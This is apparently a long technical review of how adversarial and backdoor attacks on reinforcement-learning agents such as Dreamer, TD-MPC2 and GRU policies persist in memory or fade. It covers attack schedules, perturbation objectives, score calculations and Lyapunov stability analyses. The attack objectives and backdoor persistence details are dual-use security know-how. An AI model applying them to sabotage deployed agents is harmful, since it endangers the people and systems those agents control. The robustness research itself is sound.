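In Finger Spin, the attack is unlikely to have left the robot in a position from which no agent could easily recover. DreamerV3 chose almost the same actions during exposure with and without the persistence term, so the finger should have been in a similar position when the sphere disappeared. The version without the term mostly went back to normal, and so did TD-MPC2.

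The recurrent state is a more plausible explanation. In Finger Spin, a tampered DreamerV3 agent's error fell from 0.014 one step after the sphere disappeared to 0.007 fifteen steps later. If the effect depended on a fading trace, the error should have grown. Huang and colleagues also plotted the recurrent state in two dimensions and found that it moved into a region associated with the target action and stayed there. They call this region a "decision basin" but caution that the plot does not establish that it is a true attractor, a set of states to which the system returns by itself.

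The environment could still have helped to keep the agent there. The persistence term trained the model on the accurate images that follow the sphere's removal, which show the finger wherever the target action has left it. The model may have learned to respond to that position with the target action, which would then hold the finger in place. This loop could continue to the end of the episode even if the agent's memory no longer held any trace of the sphere. It would also explain how eight steps of training could produce an effect lasting about 170 steps. The term that protects normal behaviour might not prevent this, because a normal agent may seldom put the finger in that position.

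TD-MPC2 could in principle learn a similar loop without recurrent memory, but its persistence training covered only two steps, which gave it less opportunity to do so. Training it over eight steps would show whether it recovers because of its short observation window or its shorter training.

Replacing the agent's memory just after the sphere disappears could separate these explanations for the Dreamer agents. The replacement state would be computed from the same run's history, with the sphere edited out of the images. If the agent still repeated the target action, the robot's situation would be enough to sustain that action. Huang and colleagues do not report such a test.

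## Dreamer agents after an attack stops

The Dreamer agents that were tampered with in *TrojanWorld* could repeat a target action until the episode ended, largely because training had rewarded them for it. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary Dreamer-type agents and left part of each episode clean, which gave the agents a chance to recover. Every attack altered many frames, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a single false frame can do.

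### Agents and attack schedules

The four victim agents (Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro) share the same kind of recurrent state. They differ mainly in an extra training objective that shapes how they encode images. Dreamer learns to reconstruct each image, R2-Dreamer learns features that do not duplicate one another, Dreamer-InfoNCE learns to tell images apart, and Dreamer-Pro learns to group them around typical examples.

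The benchmark has 20 tasks, but the timing study used only four, all from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. Zhang and colleagues altered every frame, only the first half of the episode, only the second half, or every 2nd, 4th or 6th frame. They used budgets of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest budget is about twice the one that Sun, Liu and colleagues call relatively large.

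The attacker knows the agent's weights and computes a new perturbation at each chosen step. Zhang and colleagues tested five aims:

- **Policy divergence** moves the agent's action probabilities away from those it would have had on the clean frame.
- **Policy entropy** makes the agent's choice of action more random.
- **Value suppression** lowers the agent's estimate of future reward.
- **Dynamics consistency** widens the gap between the z_t that the model predicted before the frame arrived and the z_t it infers from the frame.
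- **Latent drift** pushes the agent's internal state away from its clean value.

The last of these is the most relevant to memory. It maximises

L = ‖z_t − z_t^clean‖² + ‖h_t − h_t^clean‖²

where h_t is the long-running part of the state and z_t is the part that the agent samples after receiving the frame.

### How the score works

Zhang and colleagues plot the agent's return against the budget, take the area under the curve and divide by the area for a constant return of 1,000. With four evenly spaced budgets, this comes to

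score = (R_0 + 2R_0.04 + 2R_0.08 + R_0.12) / 6,000

where R_ε is the return at budget ε. Higher scores mean that the agent withstood the attack better. The unattacked return R_0 makes up a sixth of the weight, so an agent with a clean return of 960 would score 0.16 even if every attack reduced its return to zero. The divisor is also the same for all agents, so an agent that performs worse without attacks gets a lower score.

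Random noise of the same size on the same frames provides a baseline. The paper's "Avg." column averages this baseline with the five attacks, which makes the attacks look weaker than they were. For R2-Dreamer under attack throughout the episode, that column gives 0.58, but the five attacks alone average 0.52.

### Results by schedule

The table gives the average score under the five attacks, the score under random noise, and the difference between them.

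| Frames altered | R2-Dreamer, attacks | Noise | Gap | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacks | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.515 | 0.912 | 0.397 | 0.440 | 0.872 | 0.432 |
| First half | 0.712 | 0.935 | 0.223 | 0.637 | 0.903 | 0.266 |
| Second half | 0.782 | 0.936 | 0.154 | 0.765 | 0.926 | 0.161 |
| Every 2nd | 0.740 | 0.922 | 0.182 | 0.694 | 0.913 | 0.219 |
| Every 4th | 0.934 | 0.954 | 0.020 | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.053 |
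| Every 6th | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.928 | 0.954 | 0.026 |

Attacking every 4th frame instead of every 2nd removed 89 percent of the gap for R2-Dreamer and 76 percent for Dreamer-InfoNCE. The other two agents also improved. Under the dynamics-consistency attack, for example, Dreamer's score rose from 0.803 to 0.950 and Dreamer-Pro's from 0.757 to 0.926.

### Isolated errors and dense ones

Halving the number of altered frames cut the damage by much more than half, so errors that come close together must compound. The damage would only have halved if each frame did a fixed amount of harm, or if each frame added a fixed disturbance to the agent's memory and the harm were proportional to the average disturbance, however slowly it faded.

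A single clean frame between two false ones barely protected the agents. Attacking every second frame did about as much harm as the average of the two half-episode attacks, which alter the same number of frames. With three clean frames between false ones, the agents scored nearly as well as they did under random noise.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent state, which clean observations can make more accurate again if enough of them arrive. This explanation fits the structure of a Dreamer agent, in which observations reach h one step late. Under the every-2nd-frame attack, a new false frame therefore arrives just as the correction from the previous clean frame reaches h.

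However, the agent's body could produce the same pattern. A robot arm has inertia, so if one command in four is wrong, the arm may barely move off course before the next three commands bring it back. If every second command is wrong, the single good command between errors may not be enough to correct it. An agent with no memory could therefore also do much better under the sparser attack. The results show that the agent and its body together recover from isolated errors, but not how much each contributes.

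The measured losses also limit how often one altered frame can do permanent damage. If an episode has 500 decisions, as in *TrojanWorld*'s Finger Spin task, the every-4th-frame attack alters 125 frames. If one in 100 of those frames left the agent unable to earn any more reward, it would lose about 43 percent of its return on average. R2-Dreamer actually lost about 2.5 percent of its return at the nonzero budgets, beyond the loss from noise. Even if permanent failures caused all of that loss, only about one altered frame in 2,500 could have caused such a failure. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, the figure is about one in 900.

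This estimate is an average over four tasks, five aims and three budgets, so the result could be considerably worse on one task or at the largest budget. It also covers only attacks designed to maximise their effect at the current step, not to cause lasting harm.

### Whether the early attack corrupted memory

The first-half attack did more harm than the second-half attack, although both altered the same number of frames. R2-Dreamer scored 0.712 under the first-half attack and 0.782 under the second-half attack, while Dreamer-InfoNCE scored 0.637 and 0.765. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for a memory effect, in which early errors enter the recurrent state and influence decisions after the attack stops.

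The paper also mentions that a late attack has less of the episode left to affect, and this alone could explain the difference. Suppose a task gives one point for every step an arm spends at a target. The episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the arm needs 50 of them to reach the target, so an undisturbed agent earns 950 points. An attack on the first half keeps the arm away until step 500. The agent then recovers at once, reaches the target at step 550 and earns 450 points. If the attack comes in the second half instead, the arm is already at the target and takes, say, 100 steps to be driven off, so the agent earns 550. The early attack lowers the score by 100 points more, or 0.1 on the paper's scale, even though the agent's memory recovered instantly. The measured differences were 0.07 and 0.13.

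An early attack can also leave the body in a bad position. A walker that has fallen must get up before it can earn much reward, and a pole that has dropped must be swung up again. Zhang and colleagues do not name the four tasks in their discussion of timing, so it is hard to judge how much of the lost reward came from such delays.

Of the five attacks, the entropy attack, which is designed to make the current action more random, showed the largest difference between early and late attacks in both R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE. For R2-Dreamer, moving the entropy attack from the second half to the first lowered the score by 0.113, compared with 0.056 for latent drift, 0.057 for policy divergence, 0.059 for value suppression and 0.063 for dynamics consistency. This suggests that corrupted memory did not cause the difference, since one might then expect the latent-drift attack to show it most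 clearly. The evidence is not decisive, because every attack disturbs the memory to some extent.

To support the memory explanation, Zhang and colleagues write the change in an agent's output u_t as a sum over all earlier perturbations:

Δu_t ≈ Σ_{k≤t} J_H (A_t A_{t−1} … A_{k+1}) B_k J_E δ_k

Here δ_k is the perturbation at step k, J_E describes how it changes the encoded image, and B_k describes how that change affects the agent's state. Each A_j gives the effect of one step's state on the next, and J_H gives the effect of the state on the output. A single false frame contributes one term, which fades if the product of the A's shrinks. The formula is an approximation for small perturbations, and it leaves out how wrong actions change later observations. It therefore describes the memory pathway but does not show that this pathway caused the damage. The researchers do not report measured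 values of the A's, which would show how fast a perturbation's effect on the state fades.

### How far the agents recovered

R2-Dreamer scored 0.515 when the attack covered every frame and 0.712 when it stopped halfway. The agents evidently regained much of their performance after the attack stopped, since the two attacks would have been equally harmful if the agents had stayed as impaired as they were during the attack.

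Zhang and colleagues measure recovery by the score under the first-half attack. They suggest that R2-Dreamer does well on it because its less redundant features help its state become accurate again. But the score also reflects reward lost during the attack, so an agent that resists attacks better will seem to recover better. Stopping the attack halfway raised the scores of R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE by the same amount, 0.197, so there is no sign on this measure that R2-Dreamer recovered better. The reward earned in the second half alone would be a more direct measure, especially if plotted step by step from when the attack stopped.

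### Why the drift attack was rarely the strongest

The four agents and 20 tasks made 80 combinations. The latent-drift and dynamics-consistency attacks each did the most damage in only four of them. Value suppression was the strongest in 32, policy entropy in 28 and policy divergence in 12.

The drift attack is a poor test of how much harm corrupting a Dreamer agent's memory does. In the standard Dreamer design, altering x_t can't change h_t, so the perturbation has no effect on the second term of the drift objective, and the attack in effect maximises the change in z_t. But a large change in z_t may vanish at the next clean frame, while a smaller one might alter h for much longer. To target memory, the attacker would have to maximise the change in h several steps later.

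In the published algorithm, the search for a perturbation starts from the unaltered frame, where the drift is zero. If the clean reference comes from the same stored memory, zero is the minimum drift, so the gradient is also zero. The single-step attack then has no direction to follow unless random sampling of z_t supplies one. The policy-divergence attack has the same problem, but the value and entropy attacks do not.

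The drift attack was still far more harmful than noise. When it altered every frame in the four timing tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.540, compared with 0.912 under noise and 0.442 under value suppression.

In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (2026), the same group came closer to an attack on later decisions. Zhang, Tan and colleagues describe a Temporal Enhancement Attack, whose loss spans several frames. They write that it uses the agent's memory and predictions to amplify the effect of a single-frame perturbation on future decisions. Testing whether the agent recovers would require following it through clean frames until its behaviour returned to normal or settled into something else, because an influence on later decisions could still fade.

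### One false input followed by clean ones

In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) altered only the first input and tracked the error for 30 steps. The main experiment used an untrained GRU with 64 hidden units and random weights. Parmar divided the error in the GRU's state by the error that a fresh perturbation of the same size would cause in a network without memory. This ratio was 2.26 at step 1, 1.01 at step 2, 0.021 at step 5 and 0.000126 at step 10.

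The paper calls this attack "trajectory-persistent", but the attack does not meet the paper's definition, which requires a ratio well above 1 after the first step. By step 5, about 99 percent of the initial error had disappeared. The perturbation reduced the simulated reward by only 0.0009, from about −0.506 to −0.507. Because the weights were random, the rate of decay depends on how Parmar drew them, not on anything an agent had learned.

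A second network resembled Dreamer's recurrent state but received no observations after the first, so it ran on its own predictions. Its ratio started lower, at 0.65, but later stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 through step 15. This slower decay would be consistent with clean observations normally helping to remove an error, but the two networks also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the observations.

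Parmar also placed one patch in the input of an actual DreamerV3 model, a version saved for debugging and tested on synthetic images. The ratio fell from 0.0262 at step 1 to 0.00046 at step 5 and 0.00024 at step 10. The error shrank about 58-fold in the first four steps but only halved in the next five. A few slow units or random sampling in the model could cause the slower decline.

The figure for this test gives an average ratio of 0.0087 at step 1, exactly a third of the value in the text, and the error is also a third as large. The figure shows three seeds, so the discrepancy may arise because only one of them produced a measurable effect. Even if the reported values are correct, the test is weak evidence about a trained agent, because it shows how an error fades in a model that is not controlling a real task.

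In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) altered a starting image by up to 16/255 so that R2-Dreamer's encoder would encode it as an image of a different state. The model then predicted the rewards of two action sequences, one suited to the true state and one to the false state. It scored the sequence for the false state higher in 90 percent of samples in a reaching task, 77 percent in a walking task and 63 percent in a pole swing-up task. One altered image could therefore distort the model's predictions for a whole sequence of actions, because no clean frame followed to correct them.

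They also tried to make the model predict the opposite effect for each action, but this largely failed on R2-Dreamer. The part of the model that predicts the next state does not receive the image directly, so a false image can change the agent's estimate of where it is but barely changes how the model updates that estimate. This is encouraging for recovery, because the update rule still works when the next clean frame arrives. However, their experiments do not follow an acting agent through clean frames after an attack.

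Rathbun and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder to give altered images nearly the same code as the originals. The model then preferred the wrong sequence in only 15, 7 and 13 percent of samples, respectively. Such an encoder limits how much error enters the memory, but the error that does enter fades no faster.

### What share of the damage memory carries

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues ask how much of the damage in *ARB4WM* came from a corrupted state and how much from other parts of the agent that use the altered observation. They point out that one cannot infer the cause of a failure from the attacker's objective. An attack that maximises latent drift may succeed because it also changes the current action, and an attack on the current action may leave a lasting error in memory.

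A Dreamer agent's policy receives only h_t and z_t, so an altered image can affect an action only through the agent's state. The useful distinction is between a state error that lasts for one decision and one that later updates retain. Wang and colleagues also separate corruption of the present estimate from retention of that corruption, and they found few direct tests of long-lived memory errors that lead to failures in operation.

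Their survey describes an experiment on another system, a robot planner called LaDi-WM, that shows how researchers can begin to locate the cause of a failure. The planner scored possible futures using attacked images. When the researchers restored only the final observation from which it generated its action, performance largely recovered, even though the scoring was still under attack. But that observation fed two parts of the planner, so the researchers could not tell from this result which part had caused the failure.

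Hidden-state swapping could give a clearer answer for Zhang and colleagues' first-half attack, because the simulator has the true frame for every step. When the attack stops, an experimenter could replace the agent's memory with one recomputed from the clean frames of the same run. Any reward this restored in the second half would measure the harm from retained errors. The reverse swap, putting the attacked memory into an unattacked run, would show how many clean frames the agent needs to recover when it starts in a good position.

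## GRU policies whose memory is disturbed directly

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues disturbed the agents' memory only through images and did not measure how quickly it recovered. Li and colleagues disturbed memory directly by adding random noise once to the hidden state of trained agents. In most tasks, the hidden state soon returned to its usual pattern. However, another of their tests suggests that a large enough disturbance could put a GRU into a different stable pattern that produces the wrong actions.

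### Mazes, games and memory kept between episodes

The mazes are 10-by-10 grids with about 30 percent of the squares blocked. The agent observes only the three-by-three block around it. It plays several episodes in the same maze, and each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its hidden state intact. Training rewards a short route in the last episode, so the agent has to explore the maze first and remember what it found without changing its weights.

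The other tasks are Procgen games such as Jumper, CoinRun and Heist, which are arcade-style and have randomly generated levels. The agent receives a small colour image at each step and plays each level several times, again keeping its memory between episodes.

The researchers trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs, and Mamba, a newer network that also carries a state from step to step. They did not test LSTMs.

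### Recovery from noise

After a few episodes on the same maze or level, the agent repeats the same route, and its hidden state loops through the same sequence of values once per episode. Li and colleagues found these loops in every combination of task, network and training method they examined.

They explain the loops with a theorem. Suppose the agent receives the same T observations in every episode, and its hidden state stays in a region where the network is contracting with a factor ρ per step. One episode then shrinks the gap between any two states to at most ρ^T times its original size. The region therefore contains exactly one loop, and every state in the region converges to it. With ρ = 0.95 and 50-step episodes, at most 7.7 percent of a disturbance remains after one episode and 0.6 percent after two.

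To test recovery, they waited until an agent had settled and then changed its hidden state at one step:

h′_t = h_t + ε n

where n is a vector of random numbers and ε sets the size of the noise. In the mazes and most of the Procgen games, the hidden state left the loop briefly and then returned. The paper presents this result as plots and does not state the size of the noise or the number of steps to recovery.

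The plots could also miss some lasting errors. They show only the directions in which the undisturbed loop varies most, so they could hide a displacement in another direction. They also don't show timing, so a hidden state that returned to the loop several steps ahead of the undisturbed run would trace the same curve as one that returned in step with it.

The Lyapunov exponents are more informative because they account for every direction. Li and colleagues started pairs of runs a tiny distance apart and compared them over 1,000 steps, using GRU agents in the mazes and in Jumper and a Mamba agent in Jumper. The exponents were mostly negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones, so training had produced networks in which small disturbances faded. A tiny disturbance seldom changes which button an agent presses, so the two trained runs probably received the same observations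 for most of that time. If so, the result mainly describes the memory pathway. But each exponent is an average over 1,000 steps that depends only on the first and last distances between the runs, so a disturbance could have grown considerably in between.

The researchers also checked 50 successive hidden states of one GRU maze agent for contraction. All of them passed, but the check ignores the observations and treats the network as if it changed continuously. A GRU changes in steps, so a disturbance that reversed direction and grew by half at every step would also pass.

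### An LSTM that returns to its loop out of time

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of the same kind on an LSTM agent that controls a simulated four-legged robot. The LSTM's cell and hidden states trace a loop with every cycle of steps. They disturbed these states once in each of three trials while the robot walked at 2 metres per second.

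The robot kept walking in all three trials. When the disturbance pushed the memory sideways off its loop, the memory returned to its normal course. A disturbance in a direction that matters less for walking had little effect. But when the researchers pushed the memory forwards or backwards along the loop, it stayed out of step with the undisturbed run. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) reported that the memory otherwise returned to normal within half a cycle, which is about 11 network updates at this speed.

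A lasting shift in timing is harmless on flat ground, but it could either cause or prevent a fall if the robot is shoved later. In a separate test, the robot recovered from 98 percent of hard sideways shoves at the start of its step cycle, but from only 5 percent of those delivered 200 milliseconds into the cycle.

However, this robot depends little on its memory. When Rush and colleagues fixed all of the LSTM's recurrent values at their averages, the robot still walked, at 1.6 metres per second. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence about agents that must remember something they can no longer observe.

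### Bossfight and Bigfish

In two Procgen games, Bossfight and Bigfish, the hidden state took much longer to approach a stable pattern after the noise. Li and colleagues attribute this to the enemies, projectiles and fish, which move independently of the agent and force it to keep reacting. The observations therefore don't repeat in a short cycle that could bring the hidden state back to a loop. On some levels, the hidden state did partly settle again.

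This explains why the agents might have no short loop to return to, but it doesn't fully explain why the disturbance lasted. In a contracting network, two runs that receive the same observations converge even if those observations never repeat. So either these agents' memories contract more slowly, or the disturbed agent acted differently and then faced different enemies and projectiles, which helped prolong the disturbance through the environment.

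The paper says the noise left the observation stream "otherwise unchanged". That could mean the researchers replayed recorded observations, or only that they did not alter the observations directly. Replaying the same recording to the clean and disturbed networks would separate the two explanations. The published exponents don't help because they cover only the mazes and Jumper.

### Stable loops with wrong actions

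Li and colleagues tested where a GRU's memory settles from very different starting points. They took the observations from one cycle of a settled agent's loop, started the GRU from each of 100,000 random hidden states, and fed it those observations repeatedly for 1,000 steps. They then checked whether each hidden state had settled into a closed loop and whether the actions along that loop matched the agent's recorded actions.

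Very many of the starting states ended in stable loops, but most of these loops produced different actions from the recorded ones. The researchers call these mismatched loops "ghost orbits". The loops that produced the recorded actions formed a few small, separate clusters.

If the GRU were contracting everywhere, all 100,000 starting states would have converged to the same loop, because they all received the same observations. This GRU must therefore retain some differences between starting states indefinitely, or at least for a very long time. This retention is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a single loop only inside a contracting region, and with the negative exponents, which describe only tiny disturbances.

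A large enough disturbance might move a settled agent's memory from the correct loop to a wrong one, from which clean observations would not bring it back, but the experiment did not test this. Its random starting states were also unrealistic. In normal use, each unit of a GRU stays between −1 and 1, but nearly a third of the random values fell outside that range. With hundreds of units, the agent could reach practically none of these starting states. The final loops lie within the range, but the experiment doesn't show that any false observation could lead to them.

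The label "wrong" is also strict, because a loop failed the test if even one action differed from the recording. Some mazes have several equally short routes, so some rejected loops might have been harmless.

The agent also wasn't acting during this test. If it had been, a wrong move would have taken it to a different square, where its observations would no longer match the recording that sustained the loop. Li and colleagues expect the wrong loop to break down then. The agent might find its old route, explore again or settle on a worse route that does sustain itself. In the last case, the memory pathway would have started the failure, and both pathways could keep it going.

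### Why long memory brings several stable states

Like the one-unit GRU, trained GRUs may hold information for a long time by settling into one of several stable states. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, trained GRU agents in a T-shaped maze. The first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of a 200-step corridor. After that, every observation in the corridor is the same, so the agent must remember the first one until it reaches the junction.

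During training, the researchers took hidden states from many episodes, ran the network from each one with the same constant input, and counted the different resting states it reached. The agents' scores rose as this count rose. They also prepared networks before training to have many reachable resting states, and these networks generally learned faster in long corridors. This suggests that the resting states help the agents remember, although the researchers found that the same preparation could make networks less precise on other tasks.

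These agents' task is much like the delivery robot's. If a false observation in the corridor changed the memory from "up" to "down", no later observation before the junction would reveal the error. Making the network contract everywhere would remove this risk, but it would also remove the stable memory.

A trained LSTM can also have more than one resting state. One of the walking controllers that Rush and colleagues studied had two attracting states when its sensory input was set to zero.

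### Which part of the memory holds the route

Li and colleagues also replaced the GRU maze agent's memory at the start of an episode and measured how long the agent took to settle on its best route. They had identified the directions in the hidden state that vary most closely with the shape of the agent's route, so they could randomise those directions and the rest of the memory separately.

| Memory at the start of the episode | Most common time to settle |
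|---|---|
| Blank | about 250 steps |
| Copied from an agent that had settled | about 50 steps |
| Copied, with everything except the route directions randomised | about 50 steps |
| Copied, with only the route directions randomised | about 250 steps |

Randomising the route directions in the agent's memory typically delayed it by about 200 steps, roughly the number it needs to explore the maze again. The agent did no worse than one with a blank memory, so the random values did not usually cause a lasting failure. Randomising the rest of the memory made no visible difference.

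This may be one reason agents recover so well from random noise. If 10 of 256 directions held the route, random noise would put only about a fifth of its length into them, while an attacker could aim the whole disturbance at them. These figures are only an illustration, because the paper doesn't say how many directions the researchers randomised.

Noise added directly to the hidden state could be either stronger or weaker than a real attack through the observations. An attacker who controls only the observations may be unable to produce the most damaging disturbance, because a false observation changes the hidden state only through the network's update. But that update can replace a unit's old value almost completely if the unit's gate opens.

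There is similar evidence that LSTM agents can recover from lost memory. Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control*, trained agents to move simulated robots with many different bodies. The LSTM helps the agent infer properties of its current body that it cannot observe directly. When the researchers held the hidden states at zero for the first 100 steps of each episode, the agents moved poorly during that time but later earned as much reward per step as usual. An agent can replace the lost information because it keeps receiving evidence about its body as the robot moves. The agents in the T-shaped maze cannot regain lost information in this way. The robot experiment also tested the effect of blank memories rather than false ones.

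### Attacks before the agent has settled

Li and colleagues added noise only after an agent had found its route. A false observation could do more harm earlier, while the agent is still exploring and may observe part of the maze only once. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* presents evidence that the memory of such agents works as a belief about the task they face. An agent that has found its route passes the same squares in every episode, so it has many chances to correct that belief.

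If one false observation shows a wall across the shortest route, the agent might settle on a longer route that never passes that square again, and so never receive the observation that could correct the mistake. The stability that protects a good route from noise would then also preserve the longer one. This is a conjecture, since Li and colleagues leave the period before the agent settles to future work. To test it, an experimenter could run the agent twice, alter one observation in the first episode of one run, keep all other observations clean, and compare the lengths of the routes on which the two runs settle.

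## Small disturbances that grow in continuous control

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that small disturbances grew in simulated robots. Tilting a walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start of a run made its movements clearly different about 50 steps later. The agent controlling the robot has no recurrent memory, unlike the GRU agents that Li and colleagues studied, in which small disturbances mostly faded.

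### Three kinds of agent on seven tasks

The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite. In Pointmass, the agent moves a point to a target and holds it there. In two Cartpole tasks, it balances a pole on a cart. In three Walker tasks, it makes a two-legged figure stand, walk or run, and in Cheetah Run it makes a two-legged runner move fast. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent earns at most one point per step.

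Young and Pugeault trained three agents per task with each of SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3. SAC and TD3 train a network that computes motor commands from the current state alone, while DreamerV3 has the recurrent state described earlier.

To measure stability, they copied the simulation and displaced each copy by 10⁻⁴ in one dimension of the physical state, such as a joint angle or a velocity. Pointmass and Cartpole have 4 such dimensions, and Walker and Cheetah have 18. Every 10 steps, they recorded how much the displacements had grown, then shrank them back and turned them to keep them pointing in different directions. They repeated this 100 times from each of 20 starting states. Because the displacements stay tiny, the result measures how fast they grow rather than how far apart two runs can get.

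This yields one Lyapunov exponent per dimension. The largest is the growth rate of the fastest-growing displacement. The sum is positive if a small cloud of neighbouring states gains volume and negative if it loses volume. Young and Pugeault call a system chaotic when the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative. The cloud then stretches in some directions while its volume shrinks, so neighbouring runs separate but stay within a limited region.

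### Exponents by task

The paper gives numerical values for DreamerV3's exponents, but its text gives only the signs of the exponents for SAC and TD3. The doubling times below follow from the DreamerV3 values.

| Task | Largest exponent, SAC and TD3 | Largest exponent, DreamerV3 | Steps for a gap to double, DreamerV3 | Reward exponent, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | negative | 0.0326 | 21 | negative |
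| Cartpole Balance | negative | 0.0249 | 28 | negative |
| Cartpole Swingup | negative | 0.0149 | 47 | negative |
| Walker Stand | positive | 0.1688 | 4.1 | positive |
| Walker Walk | positive | 0.1614 | 4.3 | positive |
| Walker Run | positive | 0.1345 | 5.2 | positive |
| Cheetah Run | positive | 0.0337 | 21 | positive |

The sum of exponents was negative for every agent on every task. The Walker and Cheetah tasks were therefore chaotic under all three training methods, while the simpler tasks were chaotic only under DreamerV3.

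At DreamerV3's rate in Walker Walk, a gap of 10⁻⁴ grows to 1 in about 57 steps. In Cartpole Swingup, the same growth would take about 620 steps, most of an episode. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) more simply takes 1/λ as the horizon beyond which predictions become useless. For Walker Walk that is six steps, but a gap grows only by a factor of 2.7 in that time, so a run with a very small initial error stays predictable for much longer than 1/λ.

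With a controller that took no actions, the largest exponent was zero in every task. Young and Pugeault conclude that the trained networks influence stability. But a walker that takes no actions presumably ends up on the ground, where a small displacement is unlikely to grow. An upright body is harder to control, whatever network controls it. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for reaching states where small disturbances would grow if it stopped correcting them, and this reward alone taught simulated bodies to stand up. The comparison with no actions therefore can't separate the effect of the network from the effect of being upright.

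### A change to the body, not to the observation

Young and Pugeault write that a single noisy observation "has a dramatic long-term impact", but in these experiments they changed the robot's physical state. The agent then received accurate observations of that slightly different state. The attacks described earlier changed only the observation.

The result probably also holds for false observations in the chaotic tasks. A slightly wrong reading changes the motor command slightly, which moves the body slightly off course, and the displacement then grows as it did in the experiment. If a motor is already at its limit, however, a small error in the reading might leave the command unchanged. In the simple tasks, SAC and TD3 agents should, by the same reasoning, recover from a small error in one reading.

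The paper includes a test with false observations, but the test added random noise to every observation throughout the episode, so it doesn't show what happens after one false reading followed by clean ones. In their conference slides, Young and Pugeault say that an attacker could exploit the instability to lower performance substantially with a single attack, but their evidence is again a change to the physical state.

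### Different movements and different scores

Two runs can diverge without any loss of reward. In the three simple tasks, DreamerV3's movements diverged but its rewards converged. The cart and pole kept moving within a region where every position earns a high reward, instead of settling at one point.

The reward exponents were also positive in the Walker and Cheetah tasks, but this doesn't mean that the disturbed agent scored worse. Two walkers half a stride apart could earn different rewards at almost every step and finish with the same total.

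Young and Pugeault therefore also plotted a SAC agent's total reward in Walker Walk against the size of a single initial displacement in a fixed direction. The totals rose and fell sharply between neighbouring sizes, and some were far below the agent's usual score. This is their most direct evidence of harm, though it covers only one agent and one task.

A growing disturbance can affect the discounted return because it reaches full size early. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward 57 steps away keeps 56 percent of its weight. They cite a proof by Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) that the return can become a fractal function of the policy's weights once the largest exponent exceeds −ln γ, which is about 0.01 here. All seven of DreamerV3's exponents exceed that value. But the proof describes what can happen in the worst case, and DreamerV3's rewards were stable in three of the seven tasks.

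DreamerV3's average scores remained high despite the chaos, at 949 points in Walker Walk and 973 in Walker Stand. However, the paper reports interquartile means, which discard the lowest and highest quarters of scores, so these averages could hide occasional falls.

### Memoryless agents as a control

SAC and TD3 agents have no memory in which an error could persist, so in the Walker and Cheetah tasks the environment pathway alone turned a tiny early change into a large late one. A large difference between paired runs hundreds of steps after a perturbation is therefore not in itself evidence of corrupted memory, even if the agent is recurrent. DreamerV3's observations were also all accurate, so each run's memory held correct information about its own situation.

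DreamerV3 was the only method with positive exponents in the simple tasks. Its memory may have contributed, but so could other differences from the other two methods: its network, its training objective, and its training length of one million steps instead of five million. Its recurrent state includes random samples of discrete values, so a tiny difference between two runs can occasionally produce a different sample and a sudden jump in the state.

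Another problem is that the measured exponent may be too high. Once the two bodies have moved differently, the two copies of DreamerV3's memory also differ. The paper describes shrinking the physical gap every 10 steps but not what happened to the gap in memory. If the memory gap stayed at full size, it would have kept pushing the bodies apart and raised the exponent.

Chaos also makes the hidden-state swap harder to interpret. Suppose an experimenter puts a perturbed memory into a clean run of Walker Walk and the robot's movements change completely within 100 steps. The inserted memory might contain a serious error, or only a trace of the perturbation so small that it would be harmless in a stable task. Inserting a random change of the same size, or counting falls instead of measuring distances, would help distinguish these cases.

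Rounding errors can have the same effect. Networks commonly compute with about seven significant digits, and at the growth rate for DreamerV3 in Walker Walk, an error of 10⁻⁷ would reach full size in about 100 steps. Unless the simulator and the network repeat every calculation exactly, two supposedly identical runs could diverge well before the end of an episode, so comparing two clean runs is essential in these tasks.

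### A training penalty for DreamerV3

DreamerV3 learns its policy inside its own predictions, so Young and Pugeault could discourage unstable behaviour during training. From the same starting point, the model predicts three possible futures, each with its own random samples. If the policy is unstable, these futures spread apart quickly. The penalty is

L = Σ_t [Var(S_t) + Var(H_t)]

where S_t holds the three predicted physical states at step t, H_t holds the three hidden states, and Var measures their spread. The sum runs over the steps of the prediction, up to 15 in their settings. Adding L to the policy's loss pushes the agent towards actions whose consequences it can predict.

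The penalty therefore acts on a proxy for the exponent and covers both body and memory. The published formula has no adjustable weight for the penalty, but Young's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (2026), presents it as a tuneable trade-off between performance and predictability.

The table compares DreamerV3 with and without the penalty. The last column shows how the penalty affected scores when every observation contained Gaussian noise, with standard deviations up to 1.

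| Task | Exponent without | Exponent with | Score without | Score with | Effect on score under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 | – |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 | higher |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 | higher |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 | similar |
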